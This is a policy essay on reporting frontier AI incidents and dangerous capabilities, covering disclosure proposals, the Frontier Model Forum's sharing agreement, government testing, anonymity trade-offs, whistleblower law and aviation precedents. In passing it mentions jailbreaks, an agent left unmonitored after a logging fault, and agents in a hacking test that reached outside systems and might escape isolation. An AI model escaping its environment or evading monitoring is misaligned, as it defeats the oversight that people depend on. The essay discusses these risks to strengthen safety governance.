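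A law could also fund the agencies that receive the reports, so that they can hire staff to protect and analyse the reports and help developers prepare them. It could punish deliberate or careless misreporting, and regulators could approve independent auditors to help detect it. Under the voluntary version, a developer that files an incomplete report risks at most its deposit and membership. A penalty for carelessness would give developers a reason to keep proper records before anything goes wrong.

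### An early-warning system for capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) focuses on evidence of what a model can do. The term *dual-use capability* comes from President Biden's executive order. It means much the same as dangerous capability and includes the ability to evade human control. Some of these capabilities also help defenders, because a model that can find a flaw can help someone repair it.

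Many of the 66 experts interviewed thought that current definitions were too vague. Vague definitions can lead a company to report everything and overwhelm the recipient because it fears punishment for silence, or to report nothing because it fears that legal protections won't cover its report.

The scheme adapts a practice from cybersecurity in which someone who discovers a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. It is meant to allow time for countermeasures. O'Brien and colleagues reason that these can be ready early enough only if hostile actors do not yet know that a capability exists, or know but cannot get a model that has it.

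*Finders* discover the capability. They are usually the developer's own staff, but can also be contracted testers, independent researchers or government evaluators. A *coordinator* receives their reports, decides which ones matter and sends those to *defenders*, the organisations that can do something about the danger, such as government agencies, other AI companies, providers of computing power and firms that make DNA to order.

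O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a small coordinating office, with 15 staff and $8 million a year, could process 100 to 1,000 reports annually, mostly from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report. At 1,000 reports a year, each employee would handle more than one a week. The budget covers sorting and forwarding reports, and the agencies that have to verify and respond to them would need separate funding.

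*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposes putting this office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls and was then receiving developers' mandatory reports under the executive order. The longer proposal lists the bureau among several candidates and says companies might worry less about reporting to the US AI Safety Institute because it was not a regulator.

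### What a report would contain

The two proposals differ on how much developers should tell the government. Kolt and colleagues would have them describe a model's architecture, training data and training methods, because officials cannot assess a technology they do not understand. O'Brien and colleagues would leave these details out because they are commercially sensitive and anyone who stole them from the government could use them to build a competing system. They ask instead for a full account of the dual-use tests the developer ran and their results, its current and planned safeguards, and the computing power behind the model, including the hardware's location.

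Their narrower list suits a warning system better. An agency protecting power stations needs to know what a model can do and who can use it, but usually not how the company trained it. The fuller list would help officials predict what the next generation of models will be able to do, but each additional item makes the government's files more attractive to thieves and gives developers another reason not to take part.

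### Mandatory and voluntary routes

O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to require reports from developers of the most powerful models, with deadlines and with sanctions for missing or inaccurate reports. Independent researchers, testers and employees could report voluntarily. However, many employees and contracted testers have signed non-disclosure agreements, and someone who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets might break the law merely by receiving the answer.

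In 2024 the mandatory reporting that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed depended on Biden's executive order, which they warned the next administration might overturn. It did, so their voluntary fallback is now more relevant than their main plan.

The fallback relies on Information Sharing and Access Agreements, a type of contract the Department of Homeland Security already uses. The developer agrees to supply accurate and complete information. In return, the agencies agree to keep it secure, use it only for stated purposes, withhold it from the developer's competitors and follow a set procedure for freedom-of-information requests. According to Kraprayoon and colleagues, the contract could also rule out using the information in antitrust cases. A developer that signs is bound by the agreement, but signing is voluntary, and developers with something to hide have the least reason to sign.

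### One report, from discovery to response

An invented case, which adds detail to a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, shows how the parts work together. Halden, a developer, is halfway through training a new model. In March its testers discover that the model can find and exploit weaknesses in the computers that run power and water systems, without human help and far more reliably than any earlier model. Nobody outside Halden knows this or has access to the model.

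Halden immediately limits which employees can use the model and tightens security against theft. Within a few days it sends the coordinator a report that identifies the model and marks the information as highly sensitive. The report describes the new restrictions and covers every dual-use test so far, including those on which the model did poorly, but does not explain how Halden trained the model.

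The coordinator recognises Halden's electronic signature and moves the report to the front of the queue. A specialist checks that the finding concerns hacking, then forwards it to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which leads a group of defenders against this type of threat. CISA repeats the test on Halden's model and gets a similar result. It alerts the National Security Council, and the government asks other developers with similarly sized models to look for the same capability.

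Over the following months, the agencies responsible for energy and water use Halden's model to search for weaknesses, and the utilities repair what it finds. Officials also impose stricter security requirements on developers to prevent foreign governments from stealing such a model. A year later, a hostile state trains a model with the same ability and attacks. The attack achieves little because the utilities have already fixed most of the weaknesses.

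The outcome depends on some generous assumptions. Halden tests its model during training, whereas a company that tested only before release would have lost months. CISA has staff who can repeat the test, and Halden gives them access to the model. The hostile state needs a full year to catch up, and the utilities finish their repairs in that time, although replacing old industrial equipment may well take longer. The most important assumption is that Halden chooses to report. If it had kept quiet, the coordinator would have had nothing to forward, and outsiders might have learned of the capability only when it was used against them.

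A second scenario in the proposal concerns an improvement to a freely available program for designing biological molecules. No single company can withdraw a tool that people have already downloaded, so an early report could not keep the capability out of circulation. It could still prompt DNA suppliers to improve their screening and medical agencies to start work on vaccines.

### The two designs compared

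Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and identified seven choices that anyone designing an incident reporting system must make. The two proposals compare on those choices as follows.

| Design choice | Kolt and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, with some accountability if a law adds sanctions | Early warning, with sanctions for developers that fail to report |
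| Who reports to whom | Developers report to governments, contributing developers and independent experts | Developers, testers, researchers and employees report to a coordinator, which alerts defenders |
| Type of incident | Safety and security | Mainly safety |
| How far the risk has developed | From dangerous capabilities to near misses and actual harm | Mainly capabilities, before any harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary with deposits, or mandatory with sanctions | Mandatory for the most advanced developers and voluntary for others, with contracts as a fallback |
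| Anonymity | Named to governments, anonymised for others where possible | Confidential, with limits on what the coordinator passes on |
| What follows a report | Sharing among participants, and new safeguards or policies | Verification and a joint response by specialised groups |

The clearest difference is how far a risk has developed. Wei and Heim use *hazard* for a condition inside a system that can lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. A dangerous capability is a hazard in this sense. Most mandatory reporting schemes in other industries require a report only after severe harm, and such a rule would not have applied to Halden in March.

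Wei and Heim also found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect punishment do not volunteer information. The legal version of Kolt and colleagues' framework attempts both. It might succeed because it combines sanctions for false or careless reports with a safe harbour that protects developers from liability for what they report truthfully. Developers would then be safer reporting a fault than hiding it.

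Wei and Heim's findings count against having the Bureau of Industry and Security run the system. Those who file reports tend to trust agencies that cannot punish them, and regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. The Bureau's experience of receiving reports was a point in its favour in 2024, but it has lost much of that advantage without the executive order.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

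The longest-established channel among developers is the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The Forum had a mandate to set up information sharing from its launch in July 2023. Its staff then spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what companies could exchange and which legal protections they needed. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum also tried informal briefings in that period. When Anthropic published several *jailbreaks* (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies.

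All six members take part in the pilot. They can share information about vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks, and about threats, meaning attempts by outsiders to manipulate a model or access it without authorisation. They can also share information about *capabilities of concern*, which include help with biological or nuclear weapons, advanced hacking and the ability to act autonomously. A finding like Halden's would fall into this last category.

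Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards, detecting threats, planning for incidents and doing safety research. A company that hears of a new jailbreak could train its own model to resist it, but could not use a rival's test results to plan a more capable product. The Forum's brief does not explain how anyone would detect a breach or what would happen to the company responsible.

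As far as its published terms show, the agreement also lacks the reciprocity that Kolt and colleagues consider essential. The Forum describes it as a voluntary agreement that enables members to share information, and mentions no minimum contribution. A member could presumably collect its rivals' warnings without offering any of its own. With only six companies, the others would probably notice, but a member could avoid suspicion by sharing a few jailbreaks.

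The Forum considers the first year a success. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for handling biology and hacking prompts that could have either legitimate or dangerous uses. The May 2026 brief adds that sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies.

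Neither document gives the number of items shared, how many came from each member, or an example of a fault fixed as a result, and neither cites an outside review. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. Yearly totals for each category would reveal very little, though, and would let outsiders see whether members share capabilities of concern or only jailbreaks. Until the Forum publishes such figures, its statements show that the channel works technically and that members use it, but not how much they hold back.

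Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use the Forum to exchange information about *adversarial distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on their models' answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while the Forum and the other two companies declined to comment. The cooperation has a safety rationale, since the copies may lack the original's safeguards. But copying also costs US developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to US officials' estimates that the article attributes to an unnamed source. Since rivals have a commercial reason to work together against a common competitor, their cooperation is weak evidence that any of them would volunteer an embarrassing discovery about its own model.

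The Forum plans to let in non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and to explore sharing with governments. The larger group would include companies with less to offer and less reason to trust each other, so the lack of a rule on contributions would matter more.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that these three members also hoped to launch a separate standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees FINRA, so a body without government oversight would lack an important part of the model.

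### Which biological test results to publish

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out its members' early thinking on which details of biological safety tests are safe to share, and with whom. The public would learn the research question, the general method, who took part, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted groups, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, would also receive detailed methods and results and a full description of the threat that the test examined. Specific weaknesses in a model and the data used for training would stay with the developer and the few others who need them to make decisions. The developer could share a weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

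If a developer studied whether novices can plan laboratory work better with a model's help, it would publish that it ran a controlled trial, how much biology the participants knew, and whether the model improved their performance. It would describe the tasks in detail only to the trusted group. If a participant found a wording that made the model give dangerous instructions, very few people would see it.

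The tiers are a sensible response to a real danger, but they also let developers publish more or less depending on the test results. Some experts told the Forum that a developer claiming its model lacks a dangerous capability should publish more than usual, so that others can check the claim. If the model has the capability, the developer may keep most of the details private and publish only a general level of risk. Even if every developer acted in good faith, the public would then see full reports of reassuring tests and only a line or two about alarming ones. Readers of a short report could not tell whether the developer had withheld details to keep them from terrorists or to avoid embarrassment.

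A government agency with access to the detailed results could make that distinction. The tiers are only recommendations, and they permit such access without requiring it. The Forum also notes that experts disagree over whether to publish how testers enhanced a model, for instance by giving it extra tools. Without that information, readers cannot judge how far to trust a reassuring result.

### Letting the government run the tests

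Governments can test models themselves instead of relying on a company's own account. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, does this testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all the major US frontier developers now take part. Its count includes xAI, which is not in the Forum's pilot, but omits two pilot members, Amazon and Meta.

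CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets testers see capabilities that safeguards might otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities. The announcement omits the number of evaluations for each company's models and their findings.

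An agency that can test a model itself depends less on full disclosure from the developer. The developer still influences what the agency sees, because participation is voluntary and an agreement to test models before release does not necessarily cover a system that the company builds only for its own use. Testers with limited time may also miss a capability that the developer's staff noticed over months of daily work.

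CAISI seems to meet Kolt and colleagues' conditions for government recipients better on expertise and security than on authority and independence. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI has no permanent legal basis, and that a previous director lost the post after four days amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. *AP sources* (PBS News, November 2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name, had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. A developer in dispute with the administration might reasonably hesitate to hand over an unprotected model.

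The White House also has a voluntary testing framework, but has revealed little about it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to test the hacking capabilities of advanced US models. The administration announced in early August 2026 that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the measurements or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Because the whole framework is secret, outsiders do not know which tests a company should have taken, so they cannot conclude anything when it fails to mention one. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their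 models to pass.

Companies made a similar promise in Britain at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, agreeing to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, test their frontier models before release. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement" while his company was still working out the details with the institute. The US and UK institutes agreed in 2024 to develop tests together, although it was unclear at the time which results they could legally share.

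### Schemes open to a wider group

Some channels accept reports from people with no connection to a frontier developer. The AI Incident Database and two similar public archives, AIAAIC and the AI Vulnerability Database, collect submissions from volunteers and publish those that pass review. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports by 2024, according to Kolt and colleagues. Most of its leading contributors come from civil society, as Wei and Heim point out, and its entries often lack the technical details that would help prevent similar incidents. The database depends on harm that outsiders can see, so it will not include a capability that a company finds in private testing.

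MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, opened an AI Incident Sharing scheme in October 2024. Organisations submit accounts of incidents involving their AI systems, and MITRE passes anonymised information to a group of trusted contributors. The scheme grew out of MITRE's work on attacks against AI, and it is at least as useful to a bank whose chatbot has been manipulated as to a frontier developer. Like the public archives, it covers only incidents that have already happened.

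The reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process covers developers' general practices rather than specific events. The G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting system for it in February 2025. Developers answer a standard set of questions about how they identify risks, test their models and protect them, and the OECD publishes the answers. The standard questions make it easier to compare companies than it is from system cards. But a developer can describe its testing procedure accurately and in full without disclosing what the latest test found.

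## Anonymous reporting by companies and by employees

MITRE removes identifying details from an incident before passing it on, and Kolt and colleagues recommend similar treatment for damaging reports from frontier developers. For example, a developer's monitoring software might stop checking an AI agent's actions whenever a log file fills up, leaving an agent unsupervised for a weekend without any harm resulting. Other developers could look for the same fault in their own software as soon as they heard of it, without knowing whose agent was involved. Keeping the developer anonymous would protect it from bad press and stop rivals from using the incident to win customers.

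### Who should know the name

Kolt and colleagues would hide the reporting company's name from other developers and independent experts but not from a government agency that can keep it secure. They say little about why, but competitors have the strongest motive to use the name against the company and the least need to know it. An agency may have to inspect the system, repeat a test, or recognise that three similar failures happened at the same company, and it cannot do any of these with an anonymised report.

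It is harder to decide whether to hide a company's name from experts. Hiding it protects the company from a leak or a critical article, but experts can't check whether a system card is accurate without knowing whose system failed.

This arrangement suits a company that mainly fears its rivals and the public, but it does little for one that fears prosecution, because the recipient learns the company's name and has the power to punish it. Other industries have generally accepted this limitation. Wei and Heim found that most mandatory schemes for companies are open or confidential, and they see anonymity as more useful to individuals who fear reprisals and to third parties who were not responsible for the incident.

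### When readers can guess the source

Removing the name is useful only if readers cannot work it out for themselves. Let *b* be what a company gains by reporting, such as access to the other members' reports, and let *L* be what it loses if the others identify it. If the chance of identification is *a*, the company reports when

*b* > *aL*.

With *b* = 25 and *L* = 100, the company reports only if *a* is below 1/4. In a group of six, each recipient knows that it did not write the report, which leaves five possible sources. The chance of identification is then 1/5 and the expected loss is 20, so the company reports. But suppose the report describes a test that only two of the six companies run. The other company that runs the test then knows the source, and the four that don't run it each have a 1/2 chance of picking the right one. Even at a chance of 1/2, the expected loss is 50, so the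 company stays silent.

Anonymous reporting of more serious failures requires more plausible sources. If the company's loss from being identified were 1,000 instead of 100, *a* would have to be below 1/40. The company would then need to be one of at least 41 equally plausible sources, and there are far fewer frontier developers than that.

The example assumes that all possible sources are equally likely, although readers who hear of a startling new capability will suspect the company with the most advanced model. It also assumes that the recipients make a single guess as a group, that a wrong guess does the reporting company no harm, and that nobody leaks the name. The company in the example cares only about the average outcome, whereas a real company might refuse to accept a small chance of disaster. The example also assumes that *b* does not depend on how detailed the report is. In practice,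 a vaguer report is safer to send but less useful to receive, so the group may offer less in return.

The example also leaves out what the innocent companies do. If word gets out that one of six developers lost control of an agent, each of the other five would like to deny publicly that it was responsible. Two denials would leave an outsider with four suspects and raise the chance of identification to 1/4, the point at which reporting is no longer worthwhile. After five denials, only the source would be left. This is the unravelling process from disclosure theory, and here it discourages reporting, because a company that foresees the denials will not report. Members could agree never to confirm or deny that a report was theirs, but they would be most tempted to break that agreement after the worst incidents.

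Several reports from one company can also identify it when no single report would. Suppose one report fits three of the six members, another also fits three, and only one company is in both groups. Anyone who realises that both reports came from the same company can then identify it. A scheme that gives each contributor a permanent code number would make it easy to link the reports.

Some laws cover fewer than six developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers under California's law as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI qualified as "large". Others may have crossed the computing threshold since then, or may have done so without announcing it. If there are only two, readers of California's planned anonymised annual report could narrow any entry down to those two companies.

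### What anonymity costs

Developers that read about the log-file fault might want to know how long it went unnoticed, or whether it lay in a component that they had also bought from the same supplier. They cannot ask if nobody knows who sent the report.

Anonymity also makes false reports harder to catch. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers may misreport by accident or on purpose. An anonymous company could exaggerate a fault to waste its rivals' time, and one that honestly misread its own test results might never learn of the mistake. Full anonymity also conflicts with their rule of reciprocity, since whoever runs the scheme has to know who contributed.

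People harmed by an incident lose the most when the company stays anonymous. A hospital whose network an AI agent has entered cannot claim compensation from a developer it cannot identify. Wei and Heim describe a similar problem with ordinary products, where manufacturers have used broad court orders and confidential settlements to keep defects from the public. A scheme could reduce the problem by offering anonymity only for near misses and capabilities found in testing, which have not yet harmed anyone. When an incident has harmed someone, at least that person should learn the developer's name.

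Anonymity removes the rewards of reporting as well as the penalties. A company that openly reports a near miss may persuade some customers that it looks for faults and admits them, but an anonymous report earns it no credit. The public may think worse of all six developers, including the five that had nothing to do with the failure.

### Intermediaries, delay and totals

A trusted intermediary can solve several of these problems. It knows which company made the report but withholds the name from other recipients. It can pass questions back to the company, ask for evidence, record that the company has contributed, and put a victim in touch with the company. The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues propose could do this, as could the Frontier Model Forum, though the Forum would have to keep information about a member secret from the others.

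Anyone suing a developer would want the intermediary's files. Wei and Heim advise lawmakers to settle in advance whether a court can demand incident reports. They cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The physicians were predicting their own behaviour, and AI companies may respond differently. Still, a company with more money at stake has no obvious reason to worry less about lawsuits.

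An intermediary can remove details from a report but cannot increase the number of suspects. How much less useful the report becomes depends on the failure it describes. The log-file report remains useful after an editor has cut the name of the test, the date and the agent's task. For the test that only two companies run, removing the description of the test brings the chance of identification back to 1/5, but may also remove what the other companies needed to check.

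Delaying a report can make its source harder to identify. If all six companies start running the unusual test within a year, a report released at the end of that year has five possible sources instead of two. Until then, the other companies remain exposed to the same fault, so delay is acceptable for a general lesson about how tests go wrong and a poor choice for a warning that something is about to go wrong. Delay also fails to hide the source if enough of the story has already reached the press for readers to match the two accounts.

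Combining reports into totals hides individual companies well when there are hundreds of them, but in a group of six, each member can subtract its own reports from the total. If an annual summary lists three losses of control and a member had two of them, it knows that one of its five rivals had the other. Statistical offices often suppress figures based on too few respondents, but if each figure required reports from at least five of the six developers, the summary would contain few figures. Engineers also cannot learn from a total what they need to fix.

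Anonymity works best for failures that could have happened at any company, such as a log file filling up. Most other companies can also learn from these failures, so a scheme limited to them would still be worth having. Anonymity is least effective for a new dangerous capability, because often only one company has a model good enough to show it. A developer that finds such a capability cannot count on hiding its identity from its rivals, so a confidential report to a government is more realistic.

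### Employees and exit agreements

An employee who reports anonymously conceals their identity from the company, but the report can name the company and reveal what it has withheld. When a developer doesn't disclose its test results, the people who ran the tests know whether they found anything alarming.

OpenAI's treatment of departing staff became public in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, even though refusing put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained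 that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Companies have other ways to discourage criticism, but it can be hard to tell from outside whether a dismissal is one of them. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot settle who is right, and colleagues deciding whether to speak up probably can't either.

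US law leaves many such employees exposed. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Federal protections for private-sector employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical employee who, before the agents in OpenAI's hacking test reached Hugging Face, warned the government that they might escape their isolated environment. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person.

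### California's protections

SB 53 has filled part of this gap since January 2026. Its employee section, reproduced by FindLaw, bars a frontier developer from using a contract or policy to stop a *covered employee* from making certain reports, and from punishing one who makes them. The employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists, so the section does not protect someone who wants to warn the public, as Kokotajlo did.

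The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This would help in a dispute over an employer's motives like the one at OpenAI, although concerns about child safety would probably not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

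That definition is narrow. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a single incident must risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Even a large cyberattack does not count if a person directs it. Few people could estimate in advance whether a flaw in an AI system would injure 40 people or 60, and an employee who is unsure may keep quiet. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that such activity can still be dangerous, and cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

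It is also unclear who counts as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", the group the statute covers. This could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team. Contractors are excluded either way, although developers often hire them to attack a model in search of weaknesses or to evaluate its capabilities. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and an analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes.

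The protection for reporting a breach of SB 53 itself is broader, since it extends to every employee, covered or not. It may prove more important. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has missed the deadline for reporting a serious incident, or has published a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, can tell the Attorney General.

Employee reporting makes concealment more likely to fail. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If the authorities would otherwise discover one concealed incident in ten, the expected fine is at most $100,000. If employee reports raise that rate to one in two, the expected fine is at most $500,000. This is still a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but raising the expected fine this way costs the state very little.

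The Institute for Law & AI points out that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliating against an employee, which is 0.002% of $500 million. The employee's lawsuit is the stronger deterrent, because a court can award damages and legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

What happens after a report is less clear. If the company has broken no law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a warning of catastrophic risk, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The Attorney General will also report to the governor and legislature each year on employees' disclosures. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that these reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so the public may learn that employees have raised an alarm but not at which company.

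### Anonymity inside the company

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made the report each month on the status of its investigation and any action taken, which presumably requires a system that can deliver messages to people without identifying them. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint, and an employee who finds the monthly updates unconvincing can still go to the Attorney General.

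An employee is often easier to identify than a company. Suppose that only four people worked on a test and one of them reports a problem. Their manager has four suspects, so *a* is 1/4. With the same values as before, *b* = 25 and *L* = 100, the expected loss is also 25, so the employee gains nothing by reporting. Legal protection can change this result without making the employee harder to identify. If the chance of winning compensation halves the loss from retaliation to 50, the expected loss drops to 12.5 and the employee reports. Because anonymity reduces the chance of retaliation and the law reduces the damage, each matters more when the other is weak.

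Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim. Someone who sincerely reports a suspicion based on thin evidence has used the channel properly, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that they may have no claim under its retaliation provision if the company identifies them and retaliates. Early suspicions usually rest on thin evidence, and they are the reports a safety team should most want to hear.

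The narrow definition of a covered employee also makes it easier to identify who sent a report. The institute thinks all employees can most likely use the channel to report violations of the law, but only covered employees can use it to warn of catastrophic risks that involve no violation. If a company reads "covered" to mean a safety team of ten people, any such warning must have come from one of them. Opening the channel to all staff and contractors would make those ten people harder to identify, even if nobody else used it.

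Employees who distrust their company's internal channel may prefer an outside one. California's Attorney General has a telephone hotline. In the EU, the AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models within the European Commission, opened an online tool in November 2025 for anonymous reports of suspected breaches. With an outside channel, the employer cannot trace a report through its own computers, but the contents can still reveal who wrote it. Unlike California's, EU whistleblower law also protects family members. This matters around San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI and an employer could retaliate against one partner for what the other reported.

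Stronger whistleblower protection could make some companies more secretive with their own staff. Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they fear a court will see them, and a developer worried about whistleblowers could similarly restrict test results to a few trusted people. But SB 53 also gives developers one reason to be more open with staff, because employees who know that the company has already reported an incident have no need to tell the Attorney General that it failed to do so.

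### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It would protect people who report a security vulnerability, a violation of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties for such a danger.

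The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added contractors. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under the original bill, as summarised in Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an employee could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager.

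| | California's SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| How serious the danger must be | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Substantial and specific, with no set number |
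| Who can receive the report | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Congress, Justice Department, managers |
| What a wronged employee can win | Damages, legal fees and court orders | The job back and double the lost pay |

The bill offers no reward for information, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for people who report securities fraud. An employee with $2 million in shares could therefore still lose heavily by reporting a danger, if the shares depend on the employer's goodwill and the case takes years. Sayidali and colleagues approve of the bill's ban on contract clauses that force employees to take retaliation claims to private arbitration. Without the ban, a company could settle a claim out of public view, and the reported danger might stay hidden too.

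The bill has wide support but has moved slowly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in favour of it to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chaired the committee responsible for it. The bill went to that committee in May 2025, and Legisletter's summary of June 2026 showed no action since. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500.

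The defence bill offers another route, since Congress treats it as a bill that must pass every year. It was also unfinished in November 2026, and Defense Daily's *Kaine* quotes a senior member of the Senate Armed Services Committee who expected it to be resolved together with the defence spending bill. Time is short because bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses, and many of their members have promised closer oversight of AI companies.

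## Evidence from aviation, cybersecurity, chemicals and medicine

Airlines, chemical manufacturers and drug companies have decades of experience with getting people to report bad news. Some of their schemes protect those who report, some rely on promises, and one is a legal duty that the authorities have hardly enforced. In several cases, researchers could compare what participants disclosed or promised with an independent record of what happened. Nobody can yet do that for frontier AI, so these industries offer the best available evidence on how the deterrents to disclosure work in practice.

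### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In October 1974, a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. The United pilots told their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975 and a year later asked NASA to receive the reports. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its power to punish would discourage people from trusting and using the scheme. The FAA still funds the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs.

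NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles a report. Suppose a pilot misreads a faded marking and taxis onto closed pavement. She fills in a form, putting her name and contact details on a strip at the top. Two analysts read it within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, and one of them may telephone her to clarify what happened. They combine her report with any others about the same event. After the analysis, they send the strip back to her as proof that she reported, remove all identifying details, including the names of people and companies, and destroy the original. Reports that merit full analysis go into a public database.

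The order of these steps avoids one of the main drawbacks of anonymity, because the analysts can question the pilot while they still know who she is. Afterwards NASA's files no longer contain her name, so nobody can obtain it from them. A coordinator for AI incidents could copy this procedure without waiting for a law on whether courts can demand its records, but it would have to destroy the records before anyone sued.

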